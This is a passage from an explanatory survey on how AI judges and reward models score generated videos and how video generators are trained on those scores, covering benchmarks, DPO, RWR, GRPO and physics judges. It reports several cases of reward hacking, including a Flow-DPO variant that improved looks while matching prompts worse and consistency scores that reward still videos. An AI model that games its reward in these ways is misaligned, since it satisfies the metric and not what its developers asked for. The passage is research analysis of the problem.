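Running all these models on every video would take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues ran them once on 29,348 videos and trained 8B models on the results. The trained model takes eight frames and a prompt, and writes an analysis and a rating for each criterion. It no longer makes the checklist, so nothing ensures that it carries out the checks its analysis describes.

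People labelled only the 250 test videos.

| Average error on the five-point scale | Follows the prompt | World coherence | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.77 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.93 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| FIRM-Video-8B, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Full checklist method | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

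The small model kept most of the full method's accuracy, matching the human rating exactly 42% of the time and coming within one point 84% of the time. It improved most on the general models in world coherence, where they did badly. Part of this gain may come from the annotators and the checklists using the same criteria, which the general models had to interpret from a prompt. On MJ-Bench-Video, which other researchers labelled, Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest overall accuracy at 33.1%, and the two FIRM-Video models scored 27.8% and 31.1%.

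### One video, scored each way

The table shows what each scorer might return for video 1, in which the man and the cat barely move. GPT-4V's ratings are real, and the other outputs are illustrative.

| Scorer | Source of its training labels | Output for video 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, prompted | No training on video ratings for this task | 5 for the prompt and 3 for quality, with reasons |
| VideoRM | GPT-4V and people | 0.4 |
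| VideoReward | People | Visual 0.9, motion −0.8, text 1.1 |
| VisionReward | People | 64 answers and a total of 1.7 |
| VideoScore2 | People and Claude | An analysis, then 4, 5 and 4 |
| UnifiedReward | People and AI models | "4", or "video 2 is better than video 1" |
| UnifiedReward-Think | People and AI models | Written scores for videos 1 and 2, then a choice |
| FIRM-Video-8B | AI models | Three analyses, with ratings of 4, 5 and 5 |

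The choice of criteria matters as much as the form of the output. VideoReward's instructions call for a low motion score if a video is largely static. He et al. deliberately left out the amount of motion as a criterion because it depends mostly on the prompt. FIRM-Video's coherence checks look for faults, and a still scene has few. Such a scene would lose points mainly if a question about the prompt, such as whether a man is typing, revealed that the action was missing.

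### VideoGen-RewardBench

Liu and colleagues also built VideoGen-RewardBench, the benchmark on which researchers most directly compare these scorers. It has 26,457 pairs drawn from 4,923 videos, each four to six seconds long, that 12 generators made from 420 prompts. Annotators compared the videos in each pair on visual quality, motion quality, match to the text and overall quality, choosing the better video or declaring a tie on each.

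Accuracy without ties counts only the pairs where people chose a winner, so random scores are right about half the time. Accuracy with ties adds a tie as a third possible verdict. Most scorers give each video a number, so the evaluation treats two videos as tied if their scores are close enough. It tries every possible cutoff for the score difference and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. This slightly inflates the accuracy because the cutoff is chosen using the test answers.

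Random scores are right 50.3% of the time when tied pairs are excluded and 41.9% when they are included, which implies that about 17% of pairs are ties on overall quality. A scorer that never declares a tie can therefore reach at most 83% with ties included. VideoReward reaches 73.6% without ties, and multiplying that by 0.83 gives about 61%, almost exactly its reported accuracy with ties. For overall quality, accuracy with ties therefore adds little to accuracy without them. For motion, accuracy with ties can mislead, because people called about 59% of pairs a tie and a scorer that always answered "tie" would be right that often.

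Wang and colleagues report these overall results. The figures for random scores come from Liu and colleagues.

| Scorer | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.3% | 41.9% |
| VideoScore | 49.9% | 42.1% |
| VisionReward | 68.2% | 57.4% |
| VideoReward | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 79.3% | 66.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, answering directly | 79.9% | 64.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, with reasoning | 80.5% | Not tested |

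VideoScore, the 2024 predecessor of VideoScore2, does no better than chance here, although it scored 70.6% on the older clips in GenAI-Bench. Its training videos were short and low-resolution, with obvious faults that are less common in videos from newer generators. A reward model can become outdated as generators improve, even if nobody trains a generator on its scores. UnifiedReward was trained partly on the same old ratings and did far better, so old labels can still be useful when combined with other data.

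VideoScore2 did not do well on this benchmark either. In He and colleagues' own test, it scored 51.5% with ties, while VideoReward scored 59.7%. UnifiedReward scored only 53.3% in that test, 13 points below its result in the table. He and colleagues appear to have had UnifiedReward rate videos one at a time, and they called a tie whenever two scores differed by no more than 5% of the scale. How a scorer is used can evidently matter more than which of two good scorers is used.

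Small differences near the top of the table are also less reliable than the number of pairs suggests. Each video appears in an average of about 11 pairs, and all the pairs share 420 prompts, so one misjudged video can cause several errors. The 0.6-point gain from written reasoning could depend on a modest number of videos. The comparisons leave out general models prompted to score videos, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, so they can't show whether training a specialized scorer is still worthwhile.

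## How is a video generator trained on the scores?

Developers can train a video generator on its highest-scoring videos, on comparisons between good and bad videos, or with the scorer's gradient, which indicates how a small change to a video would change its score. In December 2024, Furuta and colleagues used the first two methods with Gemini's judgments and raised the share of videos that people accepted from 19.4% to as much as 34.1%. Later methods often collect new scores throughout training, but many of their scorers were trained on human labels.

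### The shared objective

Furuta and colleagues begin with the trade-off described earlier, which is to raise the reward but stay close to the original model. For a prompt c, the policy should make videos x for which this quantity is high on average:

r(x, c) / β − log[p(x | c) / p₀(x | c)]

Here r is the reward, p(x | c) is the probability that the policy makes the video, and p₀(x | c) is the probability that the original model makes it. The average of the second term over the policy's own videos is the KL divergence. A larger β puts more weight on staying close to the original model.

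The best possible policy has an exact formula:

p*(x | c) = p₀(x | c) × exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c)

It multiplies the original probability of each video by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(c) rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted video and 0 for a rejected one, and the judge accepts 20% of the original model's videos. The judge would accept about 40% of the best policy's videos with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 97% with β = 0.2. But if the original model never makes a certain kind of video, the best policy never makes it either, however high the reward.

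Nobody can calculate Z(c), because that would require the reward of every possible video. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) and DPO can each bring a network close to the best policy without Z(c).

### From the objective to two losses

RWR has the policy imitate videos from the original model. In theory, each video's weight is exp(r / β) / Z(c). Furuta and colleagues drop Z(c) and use the reward itself as the weight. They also replace the probability of the finished video, which is too hard to compute, with the error the network makes when it predicts the noise in a noisy copy of the video:

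RWR loss = r(x, c) × ‖added noise − predicted noise‖²

With accept/reject labels, this is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted videos. Keeping the exponential, with β = 1, would have given accepted videos a weight of about 2.7 and rejected ones a weight of 1, so the policy would still learn to imitate its rejected videos, though less strongly.

DPO uses the same formula for the best policy but solves it for the reward:

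r(x, c) = β log[p(x | c) / p₀(x | c)] + β log Z(c)

Two videos made for the same prompt have the same Z(c), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. Prediction errors again take the place of probabilities:

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × [gain on the better video − gain on the worse video])

The gain on a video is the frozen original model's squared error minus the policy's squared error on the same noisy copy. At the start of training, the gains on both videos are zero and the loss is 0.69. The two models' errors differ very little, so Furuta and colleagues set β to 5,000. If the policy's error then falls by 0.0001 on the better video and rises by 0.0001 on the worse one, the loss drops to 0.31. Half of that change comes from predicting the worse video less accurately. This is how DPO makes rejected videos less likely,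 which RWR never does directly.

### Training on Gemini's verdicts

To test the two losses, Furuta and colleagues trained their own generator on Something-Something-V2, a collection of 160,000 short clips of simple actions with everyday objects. The generator has 3 billion parameters and makes 16 frames from a prompt and a first frame. One network makes a video of 24 by 40 pixels, and another enlarges it to 192 by 320. Fine-tuning changed only the first network.

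The experiment used 160 prompts that are hard for video generators, 120 for training and 40 for testing. The prompts involve taking something out of a container or out of view, handling several objects, bending or tearing things, moving something in a given direction, or making something fall. The original model made 128 videos for each training prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted or rejected each video.

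The researchers then repeated the training with four other rewards: optical flow, HPSv2, PickScore (a similar reward model for images) and CLIP (a fixed metric of how well an image matches a text). As a control, they also fine-tuned the generator on its own videos without labels.

For the final test, each model made 32 videos per prompt, and the researchers averaged the results over the top eight. That gives 1,280 videos per model, 320 of them from the test prompts. Using only the top eight probably makes every model look better than it would on a single try. People rated the videos using the same instructions Gemini was given.

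| Videos that people accepted | RWR, training prompts | RWR, test prompts | DPO, training prompts | DPO, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 27.2% | 12.5% | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| HPSv2 | 26.0% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 25.0% |
| PickScore | 25.7% | 11.6% | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Optical flow | 28.8% | 10.0% | 26.9% | 24.1% |
| Gemini's verdicts | 33.6% | 23.4% | 36.0% | 28.1% |

The original model's acceptance rate was 19.8% on the training prompts and 18.1% on the test prompts. Over all 160 prompts, training on Gemini's verdicts raised the rate from 19.4% to 31.1% with RWR and to 34.1% with DPO.

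RWR tended to overfit. With three of the five rewards, it did worse than the original model on the test prompts, and so did the control, at 13.4%. DPO improved on the original model with every reward. Furuta and colleagues suspect that a policy generalises poorly if nothing pushes it away from bad videos. DPO also did less damage on about 8,500 other prompts, where a standard measure of the distance between generated and real videos rose from 10.8 to 12.0 after DPO and to 13.6 after RWR.

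The evidence for Gemini over the other rewards is strongest on the training prompts, where it led by 9 points with DPO. On the test prompts, people accepted 90 of 320 videos from the DPO model trained on Gemini's verdicts and 80 from the one trained on HPSv2, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement over the original model, which had 58 videos accepted, is more convincing.

Gemini's evaluations showed a much smaller improvement than human evaluations did. Gemini accepted 52.7% of the original model's videos, 56.4% after RWR and 56.2% after DPO. GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, accepted 44.5% of the original model's videos, 46.8% after RWR and 46.2% after DPO. Gemini's evaluations showed the largest gains for prompts involving several objects or something falling. Actions with several steps remained difficult. For example, when asked to put a bottle opener into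 a drawer, the trained generator got stuck on the first step.

Furuta and colleagues ran a second round, in which the improved policy generated new videos and Gemini labelled them. Gemini's acceptance rate rose again with RWR, from 56.4% to 58.8%, but barely changed with DPO, from 56.2% to 56.3%. They think the videos in each pair had become about equally good after one round, which made it hard to tell which was better. RWR only uses a label for whether each video is acceptable. They therefore recommend DPO for a fixed set of videos and RWR for anyone with the resources to repeat the process.

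Preliminary experiments with openly available generators showed no sign of improvement. Gemini accepted only 4.2% of VideoCrafter's videos and 10.8% of those from CogVideoX-2B and Wan 2.1-1.3B. These generators made sharp, realistic pictures, but the objects often stayed still. With 128 attempts per prompt, a 4.2% acceptance rate would give about five accepted videos, some of them probably accepted by mistake, compared with about 68 at 53%. This fits the formula for the best policy, since training can only make good videos more common if the generator already makes some. It also means the main results come from a small generator built for the purpose.

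### Flow-DPO and Flow-RWR

Most large generators now use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a clean video with noise in proportions set by t, which runs from 0 for the clean video to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity, which is the noise minus the clean video. Suppose one value in the latent is 3 in the clean video and −1 in the noise. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 2 and the correct velocity is −4. Subtracting 0.25 × (−4) from 2 recovers the clean value of 3. A real generator removes the noise in many small steps because its predictions are imperfect.

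Liu and colleagues, some of them from Kuaishou, which makes the Kling generator, adapted both losses to flow matching by replacing the error in the predicted noise with the error in the predicted velocity. Their RWR keeps the exponential, so even a video with a low reward gets some weight.

For DPO, the algebra also changes β to β(1 − t)². At t = 0.1 this is 81% of β, but at t = 0.9 it is only 1%, which leaves the policy almost free to drift from the original model when the video is mostly noise. Liu and colleagues compared this version with one that keeps β constant. They used VideoReward, their reward model trained on human labels, to pick the better video in each training pair and to measure how often each trained model's videos beat the original model's.

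| Method | Wins on visual quality | Wins on motion | Wins on match to the text | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred videos | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.3 |
| Flow-RWR | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, β(1 − t)² | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.4 |

The mathematically faithful version improved the look and motion of the videos, but the original model's videos matched the text better 72% of the time. The researchers describe this as reward hacking. They suggest that changing β with the noise level trains the network unevenly, since the same weights handle every level.

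The win rates for constant β are high partly because training and testing used the same scorer. On VBench, a separate set of automatic tests, the total score rose by only 0.2 points. But people who compared the videos also favoured the trained model, so the improvement was visible. DPO did better than RWR, as in the experiment with Gemini, even though the two losses share an objective.

### GRPO: scoring fresh videos

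DPO and RWR usually train on videos that the model generated before training began. As training changes the model, those videos become less like the ones it currently generates. GRPO avoids this problem by scoring new videos from the current model.

A flow-matching generator can't use GRPO without a change to its sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a video. GRPO makes the steps behind good videos more likely, which requires a probability for each step. But the sampler's steps are all fixed once it has drawn its starting noise. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding a little random noise at each step, which turns the sampler's ordinary differential equation into a stochastic one. It also adds a correction that pulls the latent back towards likely values, so that in theory the finished videos have the same distribution as before.

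The probability of each step is then easy to calculate. The network predicts an average for the next latent, and the noise shifts the actual latent slightly away from it. Suppose the network predicts 1.00 for one value, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the value comes out as 1.10. An update that moves the prediction to 1.02 makes 1.10 about 1.2 times as likely. GRPO pushes the prediction toward 1.10 if the finished video scored above the group's average, and away from 1.10 if it scored below.

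The size of the push depends on the spread of scores in the group:

advantage = (this video's score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every denoising step of a video gets the same advantage. When Xue and colleagues used several scorers, they calculated a separate advantage from each one, because scorers use different scales, and then added the advantages.

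Xue and colleagues started all the videos in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise made training unstable and led to reward hacking. They also left out the KL penalty after finding that it made little difference. GRPO still limits each update, but without the penalty, nothing in the loss stops many small updates from taking the policy far from the original model.

They trained HunyuanVideo, an open generator from the Chinese company Tencent, on 64 GPUs, using VideoReward (called VideoAlign in many later papers) as the scorer. The generator's average score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 for visual quality and from 1.37 to 3.85 for motion. They left out the score for how well videos matched the text because it was too unstable.

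Xue and colleagues report a 181% gain in motion score, but this percentage means little because only the gaps between rewards matter. Adding 10 to every score would leave the gaps unchanged but reduce the percentage to 22%. Better evidence comes from a test with 200 prompts, in which human artists preferred the trained model's videos.

GRPO also works with yes/no rewards, at least for images. Xue and colleagues replaced HPSv2's score with 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, and the image generator still improved. An AI judge that only accepts or rejects could therefore supply the reward.

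Giving every step the same advantage is wasteful, because early steps set the overall structure and later ones refine the details. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that extend GRPO to generators, and many of them address this problem. BranchGRPO, for example, lets several outputs share their early steps before they split, so any difference in their scores must come from the steps after the split. According to the survey, BranchGRPO improved alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO and cut training time by 55%.

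### Sending gradients through the scorer

GRPO trains the generator using only which videos scored higher than others. If the scorer is a neural network whose internal calculations are available, researchers can also compute how changing each pixel would change the score. They can pass this gradient back through the generator and adjust its weights to raise the score directly. The best-known version for images is reward feedback learning (ReFL). This method doesn't work with a one-word verdict such as Gemini's, which provides no gradient.

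Xue and colleagues trained an image generator with HPSv2 as the reward and found that ReFL did almost as well as GRPO. ReFL raised the score from 0.239 to 0.357 and GRPO raised it to 0.365, while DPO reached only 0.241.

Most scorers take pixels, so the decoder first has to turn the video generator's latents into frames. This is practical when the method needs only a score. Sending a gradient back is harder because the computer must also keep the intermediate results from every decoder layer in memory. A clip of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels contains about 97 million colour values, and the decoder's intermediate results take up far more space than the clip.

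Scorers built for finished videos also do badly on half-finished, noisy ones, so pixel-based methods usually adjust only the last few denoising steps. These steps affect fine detail more than motion.

*Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the decoder by scoring the latents directly. A video generator already has to interpret noisy latents to remove the noise, so the scorer reuses the first eight layers of the generator Wan2.1-14B. A small added network combines the features from those layers into one score.

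The scorer learned from professional annotators' ratings of the motion in generated videos, most of which showed people. The researchers dropped the borderline cases. During training, they added a random amount of noise to each video but kept its label, so the scorer learned to predict the finished video's label from an unfinished version. It was right about 84% of the time on their test set, compared with 79% for VideoReward, which had not trained on this kind of data.

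Their training method, process reward feedback learning (PRFL), has four steps:

1. Choose a random point in the denoising process.
2. Run the generator almost to that point without keeping any intermediate results.
3. Run one more step, keep its intermediate results and score the noisy latent.
4. Send the gradient back through the scorer and that single step.

These updates alternate with ordinary fine-tuning on real videos, which makes the policy less likely to raise its score while producing worse videos. The table shows the cost of each training step.

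| Method | Frames scored | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL on pixels | 81 | Out of memory | – |
| ReFL on pixels, first frame only | 1 | 55.5 GB | 72.4 seconds |
| PRFL on latents | 81 | 66.8 GB | 51.1 seconds |

PRFL is 1.4 times as fast as the first-frame method but needs 20% more memory. It saves memory only compared with scoring every decoded frame, which did not fit in memory. Part of the speedup probably comes from stopping generation at a random point, whereas a pixel scorer needs a nearly finished video.

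| Text-to-video, 480p | Dynamic degree, own test | Dynamic degree, VBench | Human anatomy, own test | Human anatomy, VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0 | 68.1 | 84.2 | 74.4 |
| Fine-tuning on real videos | 44.0 | 62.5 | 92.8 | 84.8 |
| RWR | 60.0 | 65.3 | 91.9 | 79.7 |
| ReFL, first frame only | 38.0 | 62.5 | 91.7 | 84.9 |
| PRFL | 68.0 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 89.8 |

PRFL had the best result in every column, but much of the improvement came from fine-tuning on real videos. On VBench-2.0, for example, fine-tuning accounted for about 10 of the 15 points gained in anatomy. Scoring at every stage of denoising also helped. Dynamic degree on the researchers' own test was 68, compared with 44 when they scored only late stages.

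Thirty professionals compared videos for 25 prompts and preferred PRFL to each of the other training methods. The scorer rates only motion, though, and the researchers want to add other criteria. They could presumably train the scorer on an AI judge's labels in the same way, but did not try this.

A latent scorer can also guide a generator without training it. Liu and colleagues built one from a few early layers of their own generator and used the scorer's gradient to adjust the latent at each step of generation. Users can choose how much weight each criterion gets. With all the weight on text match, the guided videos beat the unguided ones 70% of the time on text match but only 46% of the time on motion. With the weight split between visual quality and motion, they won 93% of the time on motion and 27% on text match. The same trade-off arises in training, where the developer has to choose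 the weights in advance.

### An AI judge and a released generator

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, applied AI feedback to HunyuanVideo-1.5, a newer generator released by Tencent. They used the open model Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, without further training. A text model first splits each prompt into five yes/no questions, such as whether a piano in the video is a grand piano. The judge receives the video and the questions, and the reward for each question rises with the probability the judge gives to the correct answer. A probability of 90% earns −0.11, and a probability of 10% earns −2.30. The average of the five rewards is the video's score for GRPO.

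The method, TVRL, also uses the judge's gradient, but only to find which parts of the video most affect the answers. GRPO then concentrates its update on those parts. If the question is whether someone is wearing sunglasses, the update should mostly affect the face, not the background. The judge's gradient never enters the generator, so training doesn't need to store the decoder's calculations or the chain of denoising steps. Diffusion-DRF, an earlier 2026 method, does send a judge's gradient all the way through the generator.

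Wang and colleagues ran GRPO with four scorers, each with and without this targeting. The original generator scored 54.09 on VBench-2.0.

| Scorer | Source of its training labels | Ordinary GRPO | TVRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | People | 54.18 | 55.54 |
| VideoScore2 | People and Claude | 54.66 | 55.99 |
| UnifiedReward2 | People and AI models | 54.82 | 56.67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | No training on video ratings for this task | 54.54 | 57.69 |

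Ordinary GRPO improved the total by less than a point with every scorer. With DanceGRPO's way of adding noise and Qwen as the judge, the total fell to 50.84, and TVRL brought it back only to 53.52. Each run lasted only 100 updates, and longer training might have achieved more. Even so, the runs are a useful check on the large gains in DanceGRPO, which measured them with the same scorer it used to train the generator.

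The improvement seems to depend on weighting the right parts of the video. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the weights across the video, the total dropped to 53.70. Weights from a vision model that did not use the questions gave 55.48, so focusing on prominent parts of the picture explains some of the improvement.

The size of the judge also mattered. With the same method, a judge with 0.8 billion parameters left the generator worse than before training, at 51.85. The generator scored 56.02 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 57.69 with the 9-billion-parameter one. Each judge supplied both the scores and the locations, so the experiment can't show which of the two improved.

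Eight people compared the videos without knowing which model had made them, judging only how well they matched the prompt. They found a modest improvement, preferring TVRL to the original generator in 31.3% of comparisons and the original in 19.2%, and calling the rest, about half, ties. Against ordinary GRPO, TVRL won 36.3% of comparisons and lost 23.3%.

There is less evidence about commercial generators. Xue and colleagues, several of them at ByteDance, wrote in May 2025 that production models relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because earlier forms of reinforcement learning had been unstable at large scale. ByteDance's report on its generator, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), cites DanceGRPO and RewardDance, a project on larger reward models for images and video. The citations show that Seedance's developers knew of these methods, but not whether they used them or whether people or AI models supplied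 the labels.

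## Can AI judges assess motion, consistency over time and physics?

AI judges can now read a clear outcome, such as the number on a rolled die, almost as well as a person. The best commercial models can also identify which of two actions came first if the frames show the order. Judges are much weaker at detecting impossible motion, and even the best judges' physics scores only loosely match human ratings. The usual fixed measures of motion and consistency cost less to run but can't distinguish plausible movement from impossible movement.

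### Scores that ignore order

The simplest way to score a video is to rate each frame with an image model and add up the results. Furuta and colleagues did this with CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. Because the ratings are summed, the order of the frames doesn't affect the score.

Suppose a video has three frames, in which a cup stands on a table, hangs in mid-air and lies broken on the floor. If the image model scores these frames 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the total is 2.4. If the video runs backwards, the pieces leap off the floor and form a cup, but the total is still 2.4, as it is for all six possible orders of the frames.

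The total is also the same whether the fall takes half a second or ten seconds, and it doesn't depend on cause and effect either. If a hand knocks the cup off the table, moving the frame with the hand to the end doesn't change the total, although the cup now falls before anyone touches it.

Repeating the best frame gives the highest total score. Three copies of the frame with the cup on the table score 2.7, more than any version in which the cup falls.

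### Measures made for time

Optical flow, which estimates how far the content of each pixel moves between frames, recovers part of what the sum leaves out. Furuta and colleagues averaged the largest 5% of these movements for their motion reward, so that still pixels would not dilute the motion of a small object as much. If a ball covers 100 of a frame's 10,000 pixels and moves by 20 pixels, the average over the whole frame is 0.2 pixels, but the average over the top 5% is 4 pixels.

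VBench uses the same kind of average to classify each video as moving or static, and its "dynamic degree" is the share of a generator's videos classified as moving.

VBench also measures steadiness in three ways. For subject consistency, it uses an image model to extract features from each frame and measures how similar they are to those of the previous frame and the first frame. For background consistency, it makes the same comparison with a different image model, whose features reflect the whole scene. For motion smoothness, it removes every other frame, has a model fill the gaps, and measures how closely the new frames match the removed ones.

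The table applies simplified versions of these measures to the cup, with made-up values.

| Order of the frames | Sum of frame scores | Average similarity of neighbouring frames | Average movement between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, mid-air, floor | 2.4 | 0.70 | 50 pixels |
| Floor, mid-air, table | 2.4 | 0.70 | 50 pixels |
| Table, floor, mid-air | 2.4 | 0.55 | 75 pixels |
| Table, table, table | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0 pixels |

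Comparing neighbouring frames detects the scrambled version in the third row but not the backwards one, because the similarity and the amount of movement between two frames are the same in either order. The still video has the highest similarity and the least movement, so a generator trained on consistency alone can learn to produce still videos. Adding a reward for movement would counter this, but no weighting of the two measures can distinguish a video of a cup falling and breaking from the same video played backwards.

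These measures may also barely change even when people see a large improvement. When Furuta and colleagues used DPO to train their generator on Gemini's judgments, people accepted far more of its videos, but subject consistency rose only from 0.777 to 0.782 and motion smoothness from 0.927 to 0.928. RWR raised both measures further, to 0.789 and 0.930, but people accepted fewer of the resulting videos than with DPO.

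### Learned judges of motion and consistency

A judge trained on human preferences can assess motion about as well as other qualities. On the February 2025 leaderboard of *VideoGen-RewardBench*, VideoReward, which learned from human comparisons, picked the video that people preferred in 75.7% of pairs for visual quality, 74.7% for motion and 72.2% for match to the text. The next-best model scored between 59% and 61% on all three.

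These figures leave out ties, though, which are common for motion. With ties included, VideoReward judged motion correctly 66.0% of the time, only 7 percentage points better than answering "tie" every time.

General models prompted to rate videos have more trouble with consistency. In *MJ-VIDEO*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people compare 5,421 pairs of generated videos using 28 criteria in five groups. One group, coherence and consistency, covers whether actions continue naturally and whether objects and backgrounds keep their appearance. The researchers then had general models rate the videos and counted how often the video people preferred got the higher rating. For the best of eight open models, MiniCPM-8B, this happened in 48.7% of pairs for match to the prompt, but only 31.3% for coherence and consistency.

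Random choice would reach 50%, so the models must often have given both videos the same rating, which counted as an error. A judge that rates both videos the same is less harmful for training than one that prefers the wrong video, but a tied pair provides no training signal for the generator.

Tong and colleagues also trained a reward model on the human labels. It scores a video on all 28 criteria and weights the scores according to the prompt and the video, whereas VisionReward always uses the same weights. Suppose a video scores 0.4 for consistency and 0.9 for following the prompt. If the model weights these 0.6 and 0.4, as it might for a sports video, the total is 0.60. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.80. On other pairs from the same collection, they report a 17.6% improvement over existing video reward models in picking the better video overall.

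Gemini-2.5-Pro, a newer general model, shows a similar weakness. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) compares its ratings of 1,146 videos with human ratings. The correlation was 0.54 for clarity and 0.49 for causality, but 0.37 for physical plausibility and 0.31 for continuity over time. Gemini was apparently better at following which action led to which result than at noticing small changes along the way. *RoboWorM* (2026) reports that judges of robot videos also struggle with physics and with checking that several camera views agree.

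### Judges of physics

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 67,000 human labels on videos from 14 generators for *WorldModelBench*. Voters checked each video against five rules: objects shouldn't move without a force, deform strangely, pass through each other or float, and liquids should flow naturally. The researchers then trained a small video-language model (2 billion parameters) to predict the votes.

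Two versions of this judge had physics error rates of 24.0% and 29.7%, compared with 29.3% for Gemini-1.5-Pro and 36.0% for GPT-4o. Voters found a violation in only about 18% of their checks, averaged over the generators. If the error rate counts each rule separately, a judge that never reported a violation would have been wrong less often than any of these models.

The trained judge was more useful for comparing generators. Its average score for each one was within 7% of the human average, and it ranked all 14 in nearly the same order as people did, although it had probably trained on most of those videos. VBench was a poor substitute. When Li and colleagues compared how often each generator beat each of the others, VBench's results correlated with their own at 0.69 for single-frame quality but only 0.28 for physics.

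For *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025), people rated the physics of videos from 1 to 5 without seeing the prompts. The videos covered 197 kinds of action, such as juggling or throwing a frisbee. The ratings had essentially no correlation (0.002) with the amount of motion, measured by optical flow, so that measure can't replace judging the physics.

Bansal and colleagues trained a judge on about 50,000 human labels. On new prompts, its physics scores had a correlation of 0.37 with people's scores, compared with 0.11 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. The judge did better when given a single rule, such as "a thrown ball should follow a curve", and asked whether the video followed the rule, broke it or left the matter unclear. It was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% for Gemini and 34.5% for random answers.

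General models have improved since then. In *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 100 VideoPhy-2 videos. When every model used the same four criteria, the best, Gemini-3-Flash with reasoning, reached a correlation of 0.35. This doesn't show whether the trained judge is still ahead, because the earlier test used a different sample and type of correlation.

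The researchers then fitted the criteria to each model. The model first lists the physics errors it detects in sample videos. A text model groups these errors into criteria, then drops, merges or rewrites the criteria that do little to predict human ratings. This raised the correlation for all 16 models, from 0.24 to 0.32 on average and from 0.35 to 0.48 for the best. But the criteria come only from errors the model lists, so if it always misses vanishing objects, a generator trained on its scores could make objects vanish without penalty.

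A more specific question can help even without fitted criteria. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) had people rate 439 generated videos of robots, then tested how well ten open models could tell plausible videos from implausible ones. They measured how often a judge scored a plausible video above an implausible one, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-VL-32B reached 55% on the main set of videos when asked simply whether a video was plausible, and 75% when the question listed specific errors, such as objects vanishing, floating or passing through each other. The list helped eight of the ten models.

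The models had more trouble naming an error than detecting one. They were only slightly better than chance at telling most kinds of violation from the others, scoring 53% to 58%, though they reached 82% for fluids. Adding motion measurements, in the form of optical flow and the paths of tracked points, raised the models' average for detection from 58% to 72%. The measurements alone reached 70%, partly by recording points that disappeared in the middle of the picture, so the models added little.

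Milkey and colleagues also found that people give high ratings to videos with little movement when asked only about physics. In one set of videos, the prompt described a property that the first frame didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses. Videos from the generator MAGI had the highest average plausibility rating, 3.1 out of 4, but only 7% of them completed the task, and the robot often hardly moved. A judge that matched the human physics ratings perfectly would still favour these videos, so it also needs to be asked whether the action happened.

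*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge trained on human ratings with large commercial models, using videos from Google's Veo 3.1. The trained judge's average scores differed from the human averages by 3.3%, compared with 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. This difference measures whether a judge is too strict or too lenient overall. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, so a judge could do well on this measure and still pick the wrong videos.

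The two commercial models erred in opposite directions. Claude's scores were 14.5% too high, and 34.3% too high when it wrote out its reasoning first. Gemini's were about 6% too low, and it sometimes found faults that people didn't. For example, people gave the reflection of a rotating teapot 4.7 out of 5, but Gemini gave it 1, with a confident explanation of how the image broke the laws of optics.

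### Order, direction and brief events

*EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a more basic skill with real videos of people handling objects. A model receives four or six frames and has to say which of two actions, such as turning on a lamp and opening a notebook, came first. In about half the cases, the frames aren't enough to tell, so the correct answer is "unclear".

| Model | Right when the frames show the order | Right when they don't |
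|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 32.9% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% |

The best open models order events about as well as the commercial ones, but most of them give an order even when they have no basis for it. Many assumed that an unseen action had happened, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. This matters for training because researchers often use open models as judges to save money. If the moment of contact falls between two frames, such a judge may report that a hand touched the cup before the cup fell, and reward a video in which the cup fell by itself.

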